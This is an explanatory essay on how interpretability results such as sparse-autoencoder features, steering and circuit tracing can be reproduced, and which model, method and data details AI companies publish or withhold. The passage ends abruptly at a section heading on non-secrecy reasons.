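# Reproducibility of interpretability research and the details that AI companies leave out

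## What it takes to repeat an interpretability result

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies what happens inside a trained model. The developers of a large language model, a system that generates text one fragment (or token) at a time, design its training process, but they do not write the procedures the model runs. Those procedures are stored in billions of numerical parameters, or weights, and nobody can tell from a list of weights why the model gave a particular answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, defines understanding a network as knowing its internal mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. The review divides the work into three steps: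 breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses.

Whether an outside team can repeat an interpretability result depends on its access to the model and on how much the original team wrote down. Much of the best-known work comes from companies that study their own models, which outsiders can't always inspect. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and inspect or change them. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only the developer and people it authorizes can inspect the parameters. Everyone else can only send the model text and get text back.

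### One study from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model represents the Eiffel Tower internally, and whether changing that representation changes what the model writes. The team first chooses a model and a layer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, has 32 layers, which process text one after another. After each layer, the model has a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. This list is a running total, called the "residual stream", to which later layers add their own results. The lists are one kind of activation, a term for the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Teams often pick a layer near the middle. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did so in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of the closed model Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

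The team then runs a large body of text through the model and records the activations at the chosen layer, say layer 15. Few of the 4,096 numbers correspond to a single concept. Researchers hypothesize that the model represents concepts as directions in activation space, and that there can be more of these directions than dimensions because they overlap slightly. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. To find features, the team trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set.

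An SAE has two halves. Let x be the activations for one token. The encoder computes how active each feature i is:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights and aᵢ a constant, both of which the SAE acquires in training. Taking the maximum with zero switches a feature off whenever the sum is negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

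where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts all of these values to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over the recorded activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, so training favours representing each token with few features. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between the two. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making every fᵢ small and every dᵢ long, without changing the reconstruction. Apart from notation, these are the equations that Templeton and colleagues published.

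A training run also needs many settings that the equations don't specify. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, informal research notes from April 2024, gives defaults of 200,000 training steps on batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activation lists, or about 410 to 820 million lists in total. The default learning rate is 0.00005, falling to zero over the last fifth of the run, and λ rises from zero to its final value over the first twentieth.

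The features of a finished SAE have no labels. One public SAE for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 131,072 features, and the team has to find the one it wants, for instance by running sentences about the Eiffel Tower through the model and ranking the features by activity. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs for open-weight models, feature 21576 of this SAE has the label "Eiffel Tower", which Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote. Automated labelling usually has a second stage, in which the label is scored. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the process. A language model reads passages on which the feature is active and proposes a description, then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

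A feature's label is still only a hypothesis about what the feature represents. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus use a written rubric to rate roughly 1,000 activations of each of several features, which tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They had more trouble measuring whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. The label is also based only on texts that activate the feature, so it gives no evidence of how the feature affects what the model being studied writes.

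For that the team turns to steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs, to see how its output changes. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the team splits the activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, sets ("clamps") the chosen feature to a fixed value v in the reconstruction, adds the error back and lets the model continue. If dᵢ has length one, the net effect is

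x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

at every token. A simpler method adds the same multiple of dᵢ everywhere, regardless of fᵢ(x). The two interventions agree where the feature is off and differ where it is already active, so the bare word "steering" leaves the experiment underspecified. Templeton and colleagues expressed v in multiples of the feature's highest activity on the SAE's training data, and typically tried values between −10 and 10. Around 100 the model tended to break down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

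If steering a feature labelled "Eiffel Tower" makes a model reliably bring up the tower when a user asks for business ideas, the team has evidence that the feature affects the output in the way its label suggests. Repeating such a result also requires knowing how the outputs were judged. In *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each steered response from 0 to 10 for coherence of behaviour and relevance to the task. A different judge or scale could give the same outputs a different success rate.

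Steering usually tests one feature at a time. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt, after replacing parts of the model with transcoders, which are easier to interpret. A transcoder takes the input of a multilayer perceptron (a block that transforms each token's activations separately) and approximates the block's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input (*Gemma Scope*, 2024). In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a variant whose features help approximate the block outputs at their own layer and all later layers. Their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. They therefore added corrections for the remaining error on each prompt they studied. They also froze the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between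 tokens. They then computed how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, drew the contributions as a graph and pruned it. With their default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Because the replacement might produce the right output through a different mechanism, they also perturbed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with the graph, with some deviations.

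### Three kinds of repetition

Researchers use the words "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely. The blog post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, for example, adapts a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Llama 3.1 8B, because Anthropic had released neither the code nor the weights. The result of such an adaptation supports different conclusions than a rerun of the original study would.

Reproduction, in the strict sense, means running the original code on the original model and data and getting the same result. Success shows that the published numbers follow from the procedure, but the conclusion may still be wrong, since a bug in the code will produce the same wrong number twice. If reproduction fails, the likely causes are a missing file or setting, uncontrolled randomness, or a mistake in the write-up.

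In a direct replication, an independent team repeats the study on the same model with its own code. Success is stronger evidence than a successful rerun of the original code, because two teams are unlikely to make the same programming error. It also shows that the written description was good enough to work from. Failure is harder to interpret, because the finding may be fragile, the description may leave out something important, or the second team may have made a mistake. A fuller record helps rule out some of these explanations, which is one reason omissions are harmful even when the original finding is sound.

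Replication on another model means that an independent team applies the published method to a different model. This tests the method but not the claim about the original model. A steerable Eiffel Tower feature in Llama, for example, is evidence about Claude only if we assume that the two models learn similar features. Ronge and colleagues, who had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, used Llama 3.1 8B and explicitly assumed a weak form of "universality", the idea that models with similar tasks, data and architecture converge on similar features. They managed to extract features and steer with them, but found the steering sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. This sensitivity counts against the generality of the claim that SAE features can steer language models, whatever is true of Claude. The same problems may not occur in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is a different model with a far larger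 SAE, and Ronge and colleagues had no means of checking.

For a closed model, an outsider without special access can attempt only this last kind of repetition.

### What a replicator needs

Every step of the Eiffel Tower study involved choices, and a team that wants to repeat it must either know them or guess.

| Ingredient | What the replicator has to know | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
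| Weights | The exact version of the model, before or after fine-tuning | The activations belong to a different model |
| Layer | The layer, and the point within it where the team recorded | The concept may take another form there, or be absent |
| Activation data | Which texts, in what mixture and amount | Concepts that are rare in the data may get no feature |
| Normalisation | The constant that rescales the activations before training | The penalty coefficient changes its meaning |
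| Training settings | SAE design, number of features, λ, learning rate, steps, starting values | The SAE yields a different dictionary |
| Rule for choosing features | How the team searched, and what it discarded | A showpiece passes for a typical case |
| Prompts | Exact wording, formatting and sampling settings | An effect on one prompt fails to appear on another |
| Steering strength | The value, its units, and whether the team clamped or added | No effect, or gibberish |
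| Grading method | The judge, the rubric and the scale | The success rates are not comparable |
| Code | The program that the team ran | Choices that the prose leaves out stay hidden |
| Compute | The hardware and the length of the run | The replicator has to settle for a smaller study |

Some of the details needed to repeat a result depend on one another. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes, and the single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest, with about a million features, became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, with about 34 million. Asking for "the San Francisco feature" therefore makes little sense without specifying the size of the SAE. Larger SAEs also take more compute to train, because training compute grows with the number of features times the number of steps. An SAE with 34 million features needs about 256 times the compute of one with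 131,072, if everything else stays equal.

Public software supplies some of the necessary details. Decode Research maintains open-source code for training SAEs, but users must fill in the size of the activations, the number of features and the sparsity setting, and the software can't tell them which values another team used. A replicator can search for missing values by trial and error. If there are five candidate layers, four penalty coefficients and five steering strengths, there are a hundred combinations to try, and a team that tries them all and reports the best has tested the original claim much too leniently. A complete list of the original values removes this problem, though the result may still not hold.

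### A detail as small as a scaling constant

Leaving out how normalisation was done can spoil a replication. It is a benign detail, meaning one that would help a replicator but reveals little about how to build a stronger model or misuse one.

Suppose that a team multiplies all activations by a constant c. The old SAE still fits if its constants aᵢ and b grow by the same factor, and then every fᵢ grows by c as well. The squared error grows by c², but the penalty grows only by c. With a penalty coefficient λ′ on the new scale, the loss is

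c² ‖x − x̂‖² + λ′ c Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ = c² [ ‖x − x̂‖² + (λ′/c) Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The factor c² in front does not change which SAE has the lowest loss. The balance between accuracy and sparsity depends on the ratio λ′/c, so the team must set λ′ = cλ to keep it the same.

Anthropic's default sparsity coefficient, λ = 5, assumes that the team has rescaled activations so that their average length is √n, where n is the number of activations per token. Templeton and colleagues also used 5, and warned that the figure is meaningful only alongside their normalisation. If a replicator overlooked this warning and trained on raw activations that were, for example, four times larger, the equivalent coefficient would be 20. A coefficient of 5 would apply a quarter of the intended sparsity pressure, equivalent to using 1.25 on normalised activations. The blog post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* points out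 that, in practice, the size of activations varies between layers of the same model.

In Anthropic's April 2024 notes, an SAE trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model had an average of 82 active features per token at λ = 2, 33 at λ = 5 and 9 at λ = 10. A value of 1.25 is outside the tested range, but the trend suggests that still more features would be active. The replicator would then be studying a noticeably different dictionary. The usual check would not reveal this, because a weaker penalty improves the reconstruction (the normalised error fell from 0.163 at λ = 5 to 0.095 at λ = 2). Comparing the number of active features with the original team's figure would be a better check, if that team published one. However, Anthropic saw this number drop by 30% between runs whose error and penalty differed by less than 1%.

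The TopK SAE design rules out this mistake because it keeps exactly K features active and needs no λ to control sparsity. In Anthropic's tests, TopK and Gated SAEs both clearly beat the standard penalty. Other designs give a replicator more to adjust. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later recipe that passes each feature's activity through a tanh curve before penalising it, which adds a second constant inside the curve. If activations were c times larger, a replicator would have to divide that constant by c and multiply the penalty coefficient by c². The coefficient is "around 10" in one place in these notes and has a suggested default of 20 in another.

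The wording of a normalisation rule also matters a little. The April 2024 notes fix the average length of the activations, while Templeton and colleagues describe fixing the average squared length. The two rules give the same scale only if all the lengths are equal. If the standard deviation of the lengths were half their mean, the scales would differ by about 12%, which is probably tolerable.

A misprint in the 2025 notes was potentially more serious. An earlier version gave the range for the SAE's random starting weights as ±1/n instead of ±1/√n. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, a reader who followed that version would have started with weights 64 times too small. Anthropic corrected the formula without saying what effect the error would have had. Anyone with the code could have caught the misprint by checking the range there.

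## What company reports disclose and what they omit

Companies publish much of what a replicator needs, but they spread it over papers, appendices and informal posts, and they publish less about models they sell. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail the one-layer model it studies, which Anthropic trained for research. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and withheld several facts about it. About two weeks later, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which covers GPT-4 and smaller open models. In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues explained the method, mostly on an 18-layer research model called 18L, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applied it to the commercial model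 Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Report | Given | Withheld or missing | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues (one-layer model) | Model dimensions, training data, SAE recipe, scoring rubric | A learning rate in the advice on choosing one | Browser for the features of 90 SAEs |
| Templeton and colleagues (Claude 3 Sonnet) | Three SAE sizes, penalty coefficient, summary statistics, steering procedure | Model size, units on some plots, the real tokenizer, final learning rates | Feature browser |
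| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (GPT-4 and open models) | Size of the GPT-4 SAE and number of training tokens | The GPT-4 SAE itself | Code, SAEs for open models, feature viewer |
| Ameisen and colleagues (18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Equations, pruning pseudocode, feature and token counts | Haiku's size, some internal analysis tools | Code for the graph viewer, sample graphs |
| Lindsey and colleagues (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Number of features, rough success rate | Haiku's size, a precise failure rate | Interactive graphs for the case studies |

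Google DeepMind avoided many of these gaps in its Gemma Scope release by publishing the SAEs it trained on Gemma 2, an open-weight model. Outsiders can load both and look up an SAE's width or layer instead of guessing.

The gaps in the other reports concern the model, the method, the data, and attempts that failed.

### Facts about the model

Templeton and colleagues identify their model exactly as the fine-tuned version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, released on 4 March 2024. They say that because the model is proprietary, they omit its size and the units on certain plots, and use a simplified tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). They introduce this list with "such as", so it may be incomplete. They kept the passage in the article version of May 2026, when Claude 3 Sonnet was several generations old.

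In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, published two days after the paper, Burget (2024) tried to estimate what it would cost to repeat the work at every layer. The paper didn't give the model's number of layers or its width (the number of activations per token), so Burget assumed 100 layers and called the result very rough.

The width also matters for choosing the size of an SAE. Bricken and colleagues reported that their largest SAE had 256 times as many features as the layer had neurons. The ratio for Sonnet's largest SAE is unknown. It would be 8,192 if the width were 4,096, and 2,048 if the width were 16,384. A team that wants to train a comparable SAE on another model has to pick a ratio without guidance.

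Units on a plot look like a trivial thing to leave out, but they can give the size away. Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. An SAE with F features and a width of d has about 2dF parameters, so training it on T tokens takes about

C ≈ 12 d F T

operations. Templeton and colleagues print F. If they also printed the compute C and the number of tokens T for one run, any reader could solve for d.

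The circuit-tracing papers show how much such a number would reveal. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature has one set of encoder weights and, on average, decoder weights for about half of the model's L layers. Training one with F features in total therefore takes about

C ≈ 6 d F T (1 + L/2)

operations. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost for two sizes of Gemma 2. For the smaller, with 2 million features and a billion tokens, they give 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. That model has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, and the formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁰, so it is accurate enough for this purpose. For Haiku, the papers give 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens, but no operation count. With that count, a reader could divide by 6FT, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁸, and obtain d(1 + L/2). Few plausible combinations of depth and width would fit the answer.

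Ameisen and colleagues reported how much compute their method needs on Gemma 2, which lets replicators plan their own runs without revealing details about Haiku. They estimated that the smaller run would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and a larger one 3,844 hours.

Model size is not benign in the sense used here, because a competitor could use it to see how much performance a developer gets from a given number of parameters. Compute units could reveal the size, so they aren't benign either if the size is meant to stay secret. Other facts about the model are less sensitive. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer, and a team working on another model needs no more detail than that. The exact layer number would help only a team with access to Sonnet.

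A reader who doesn't know where one token ends and the next begins can misread the published examples, which mark a feature's activity token by token. Burget asked why a feature for Los Angeles was more active on the later tokens of a phone number than on the area code, and why a feature for Margaret Thatcher was so uneven across the pieces of her name. Both patterns might come from Claude itself, but the way the simplified tokenizer divides the text might also contribute, and an outsider can't check.

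Anthropic was more open about tokens in 2025. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the first letter of its acronym, and the model completed it with "DAG". They explain that the model's tokenizer has a special "Caps Lock" token, so the model actually had to predict the lower-case token "dag". Anyone who repeats the experiment on a model without such a token would probably find a somewhat different circuit. It is not known whether Claude 3 Sonnet's tokenizer has this token. Printing the true token boundaries for a few dozen examples would reveal little about how to build a stronger model, so I consider this omission benign. A complete vocabulary could reveal more, such as which languages the developer prioritised.

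### Facts about the method

Nearly all the missing details of method would be safe to publish, because the settings for training an SAE reveal very little about how to train the underlying model. Many are already available in other documents. For the training recipe in the best-known SAE study, Templeton and colleagues refer readers to Anthropic's April 2024 notes. There Anthropic names the optimizer and its constants, describes a limit on the size of the gradient at each update, and explains how to set the SAE's starting weights. It acknowledges that the length of the starting directions was "set in an unprincipled way". It also asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so anyone replicating the study depends on a document that Anthropic itself considers informal.

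However, the notes give default settings, and the Sonnet study departed from them. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for their largest SAE by measuring how the loss fell with compute in smaller runs. They chose the learning rates by trying a narrow range and keeping the best. They describe both procedures but don't report the number of steps or the learning rates they chose.

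This gap makes one discrepancy hard to explain. A feature is "dead" if it stays inactive on a large sample of text, which both documents set at 10 million tokens or activation lists. The April notes report that fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, and that Anthropic had scaled the recipe to single-digit millions of features "without issues". A month later, the SAEs for Sonnet had these results:

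| Features in the SAE | Dead | Features left (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest SAE was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. The runs may have been too long or too short, the learning rate may have been wrong, or Sonnet may be harder to train SAEs on than the small models on which Anthropic developed the recipe. A replicator who gets 40% dead features can't tell whether they made a mistake or got the expected result. The learning rate is a benign detail, but the number of steps is benign only as long as the compute stays secret, for the reason given above.

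The paper's two other statistics are a weaker check on a replication than they appear, because both are bounds that cover all three SAEs. Templeton and colleagues report that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token and that the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A replicator's SAE could satisfy both bounds with an average of either 50 or 290 active features per token.

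Anthropic also changed its recipe quickly, and a replicator has to know which version a given paper used.

| Setting | October 2023 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Learning rate | Lower rates worked better; no figure alongside | 0.00005 by default | 0.0002 by default |
| Lowering the rate during training | Tried, with no benefit | Over the last fifth | Over the last fifth |
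| Length of feature directions | Fixed at one | Free | Free |
| Raising the sparsity penalty | Not described | Over the first twentieth | Over the whole run |
| Treatment of dead features | Reset them at four points in training | None | Small extra penalty on inactive features |

Anthropic offered the settings in its January 2025 notes as a starting point for outside groups, and they are more complete than the settings in any of the papers on Claude. They include a rule for the starting constants that makes about 10,000 features active on each token at first, which Anthropic considers important for avoiding dead features. Anthropic also uses such notes to report settings from its tests of other groups' designs. In one, it mentions that it left the length of feature directions free in its Gated SAE but not in its TopK SAE, a difference that a replicator could easily overlook.

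Some gaps in method are so small that only a careful reader would notice them. The 2023 report prints the reconstruction error as ‖x − x̂‖², which is a sum over all the activations. A sentence below the equation explains that the error is really a mean over the activations, while the sparsity penalty is a sum. The layer has 512 activations, so the loss that the team minimised was

(1/512) ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) = (1/512) [ ‖x − x̂‖² + 512 λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ]

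A programmer who copied the equation and used the team's λ would apply 1/512 of the intended sparsity pressure. Bricken and colleagues disclosed this detail in one clause, but nobody would have called the report secretive if they had left it out.

Released code settles questions of this kind, but companies differ in what they release. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* came with training code and finished SAEs for open models, including GPT-2 small. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), invited other researchers to explore further. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens and released a viewer for the features. Outsiders can therefore rerun OpenAI's method on GPT-2 but can't repeat any particular finding about GPT-4.

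Ameisen and colleagues released less code but documented one crucial step very well. They print pseudocode for pruning a graph, which first keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. They say they chose these thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. A second team could hardly have guessed the values, and different ones would have produced a different graph from the same features. They also released their graph viewer under the permissive MIT licence, after removing some internal analysis tools, and they name the removed tools that other teams may want to rebuild. I can't see any risk in releasing those tools, so this omission is benign too, though preparing internal software for outside users takes time.

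The last part of the method, engineering and trial and error, is hard to put into any document. In the contribution statement of the 2023 report, the other authors write that it is hard to convey how much work Bricken and Templeton put into trying out algorithms and settings. The statement in the Sonnet paper credits people with building software to run interdependent jobs, shuffle activations at scale and split an SAE across many processors. Ameisen and colleagues give some advice on such engineering, including a warning that a cross-layer transcoder needs as much computation per processor as the simpler kind, but n times the network bandwidth, where n is the number of layers. A team that didn't know this would probably waste some expensive processor time before finding out. Advice on spreading large computations over many processors might also help with training language models, so this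 is the one part of the method where I would hesitate to call every detail benign.

### Facts about the data

Bricken and colleagues write that they trained their one-layer model on the Pile, a public collection of text, rather than on Anthropic's internal data to make the experiments more reproducible. They also report sampling activations from 250 tokens in each of 40 million passages, shuffling them, and using none twice. An outsider can build a close equivalent of the model from these details. Neel Nanda, whose replication appears at the end of the report, used a different one-layer model that was already public.

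The training data for the Sonnet SAEs are less clear. Templeton and colleagues used text "similar to parts of our pretraining distribution", with no images and none of the dialogues that Anthropic uses for fine-tuning, but they don't name the sources in that passage. According to an appendix, the example texts shown for each feature come from the Pile (without its "books3" portion) and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and not from Anthropic's internal training data. The main text describes these examples as coming from "our SAE dataset". If both statements are literally true, the SAEs were trained on public text, and a replicator lacks only the proportions and the amount. But "our SAE dataset" may be loose wording, in which case the training data could be entirely different.

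The question also affects the steering results, because the paper's steering strengths are multiples of a feature's highest activity on that data. Suppose a feature's highest activity was 8 in the paper's data but 5 in a second team's texts. A strength of 10 would then mean setting the feature to 80 in the paper's experiments but to 50 in the second team's. Even a team with full access to Sonnet would need either the data or the maximum for each feature to reproduce these results.

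It is harmless to name public data sources and their proportions, but a company's own training mixture is sensitive because the choice of data strongly affects how capable a model becomes. Ameisen and colleagues say they trained Haiku's transcoder on a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data, and 18L's on pretraining data only. A precise description of the Haiku mix could reveal something about how Anthropic fine-tunes its products. A company could avoid this by publishing a list of the features found to be most important on a public dataset. Both circuit-tracing papers partly do this by illustrating features with open data.

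Evaluation prompts are easier to disclose. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 260 short passages from a version of the Pile that excludes books. To avoid trivial cases, they kept only words that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. A replicator who tested on all words would be measuring performance on a different and probably easier task. The paper also includes a sample of the prompts, with links to the graphs.

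Templeton and colleagues chose not to link to the example texts for one feature because of their content, which they describe as rather unpleasant. The feature contributed strongly to Sonnet's refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine. Yet the same paper has a long appendix that lists safety-related features with identification numbers and short descriptions, including features for chemical precursors of drugs and explosives and for viruses engineered to be deadlier. These descriptions contain no instructions and show that the model represents the topics, as expected of a model trained on web text.

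### Attempts that failed

Failed experiments are the hardest omissions to detect, because readers can't know what a team tried and dropped. Publishing them is nearly always harmless. A list of interpretability techniques that didn't work would save other researchers time and do little to help anyone build a stronger model.

In the 2023 report, Bricken and colleagues explain why they gave up on designing models whose neurons each represent a single concept, and give a worked example of why the approach fails. They also publish a result that counts against their evaluation method. When Claude scored the labels of features, those from a model with random weights had a higher median score than those from the trained model. They attribute this to the random model's many features that are active on only one particular token, which makes them easy to describe. The report gives less detail elsewhere,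 mentioning some experiments only with the note "data not shown" and acknowledging that there were no rigorous tests of the separate changes made to the standard autoencoder. Anthropic's notes for February 2024 return to one problem from the report, the dying features in very wide SAEs.

Reporting a failure without details can be of little help to other researchers. In the Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues write that they tried a tanh penalty, which improved the usual measures but made the features less interpretable "for unknown reasons". They give no settings or examples. Eight months later, Anthropic recommended a tanh penalty to outside groups without addressing the earlier problem. The new recipe also switches a feature off completely below a learned threshold and adds the extra penalty on inactive features, and either change may have solved the problem. A team that abandoned the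 tanh penalty in 2024 because of the reported failure would have been misled, and a team that tried it on its own in 2025 wouldn't know which of the other changes it depended on.

The way a team selects its cases can also hide failures. To test whether SAE features are worth the extra work, Templeton and colleagues compared them with a simpler way of steering. They took one or two texts with a concept and one or two without it, and used the difference between the average activations as a steering direction. Features worked in all seven cases and the simpler directions in only two. However, the team had picked those seven because steering with features had already succeeded there, so the comparison could not show features failing. They disclose this in the appendix and caution that the comparison doesn't show how well the simpler method would work with more examples. The appendix doesn't give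 the number of features they had tried to steer without success, so readers can't tell from it whether steering worked in, say, seven of eight attempts or seven of eighty.

Templeton and colleagues give such a denominator for a different question. Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in its largest SAE. Replicators can compare their own results with that figure, and it is more useful than another successful example would have been.

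Google DeepMind has used informal posts for the same purpose. In April 2024, its interpretability team published a progress update, modelled on Anthropic's monthly notes, with replications and negative results that did not meet its standard for a paper. Posts like this make failures easier to report, but a replicator has to know they exist and search several websites for them.

The circuit-tracing papers disclose failures in general but give less detail about individual cases. Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely their replacement for 18L followed the original when they disturbed both. One layer after the disturbance, the similarity (on a scale where 1 means that both models changed in the same direction) was around 0.6 to 0.8, and it declined in later layers. They acknowledge that this seems at odds with the success of their hand-picked experiments, and offer possible explanations.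 Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that the examples in the paper are successes. In their best-known example, Haiku had features active for words that could end the second line of a couplet, such as "rabbit", before it wrote that line. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or Haiku wasn't planning. A list of the poems in which they found no such features would let other researchers check, for instance, whether those lines tend to end in rare words, which would suggest that the transcoder lacked features for them.

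## Why companies withhold details

Companies rarely explain individual omissions. The clearest explanation comes from Templeton and colleagues, who describe Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons" and add that some decisions in their paper reflect this. Their examples are the model's size, the units on certain plots and the tokenizer. They don't say which reason applies to which omission. For the safety reasons, they refer readers to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on the company's strategy.

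### Anthropic's position on publishing

In the essay, Anthropic sorts its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, and includes work that makes language models more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work, and includes interpretability. Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but it wants to release safety research steadily to benefit other researchers.

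This rule applies to whole projects and gives little guidance on the details inside a paper. A study of Claude's features is alignment science, but the size of the model it examines is arguably information about capabilities. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic argues that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data, and that competitive races could push companies into deploying untrustworthy systems. Someone who accepts both claims has a safety reason to hide a model's size, since a rival who knew it could work out how efficiently Anthropic trains and try to catch up. This is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't make the argument itself.

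The essay contains even less about the competitive reason. Andy Matuschak, who keeps public notes on his reading, objects that Anthropic never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of which he expects to favour moving faster. His objection is also relevant to publishing. Hiding a model's size protects Anthropic's business whether or not it also makes the world safer, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic hid it for competitive or safety reasons.

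### How a plot can give away a model's size

A plot with units can reveal a model's width, because training an SAE takes about 12dFT operations. The following figures, which are invented, show how a reader could go on from the width to a rough size. Suppose a company trains an SAE with 2²⁰ features (about a million) on 10⁹ tokens, and a labelled plot puts the cost at 10²⁰ operations. Then the width is

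d = 10²⁰ / (12 × 2²⁰ × 10⁹) ≈ 8,000

The next step needs a rule of thumb. In a standard language model, each layer has about 12d² parameters, of which 4d² are in the attention block and 8d² in the multilayer perceptron. If the reader guesses that the model has 80 layers, the total is

N ≈ 12 × 80 × 8,000² ≈ 61 billion

parameters. A guess of 60 layers would give 46 billion and a guess of 100 would give 77 billion, so even a poor guess narrows the range a good deal.

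Templeton and colleagues ran an experiment that could supply these numbers. They looked for the number of features and training steps that gave the lowest loss at each of several compute budgets. A plot of the results with full units would pair each compute budget with a number of features or steps. The reader would still need the batch size to convert steps into tokens. Anthropic's April 2024 notes gave two default batch sizes, 2,048 and 4,096, and choosing the wrong one would make the width estimate wrong by a factor of two and the parameter estimate wrong by a factor of four. The rule of thumb also fails for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain several alternative perceptrons and can hold many more parameters than 12d².

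The loss axis could also reveal the width. Templeton and colleagues rescaled Sonnet's activations so that their average squared length equals the width, and they report that the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. The reconstruction error is therefore at most 35% of the width. If a plot showed an error of 2,800 (another invented figure), the width would have to be at least 8,000.

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), a post aimed at recruiting engineers, shows how easily this sort of inference works. It gives the size of the training data for the company's 2023 study as 100 terabytes, or 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each. Computers often store an activation in two bytes, so one kilobyte corresponds to 512 activations, which is exactly the width of the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied. They had already published that width,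 so the post revealed nothing new about it. A similar remark about Sonnet, for example that each data point took up 16 kilobytes, would have suggested a width of 8,192.

Numbers that are harmless on their own can therefore be revealing in combination, and learning rates are a less obvious example. Templeton and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell as a power law as the compute budget grew, and they extended this trend to choose the rates for their larger runs. A reader who had both a learning rate and the fitted curve could work out the compute budget, and from that Sonnet's width. A company might find it easier to remove every doubtful number than to check all the combinations. This could explain some of the missing settings, though Templeton and colleagues don't offer it as a reason. Removing them all would be more cautious than necessary, because it is enough to withhold one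 quantity in the equation, as Anthropic did with the training cost for Haiku.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with secrecy

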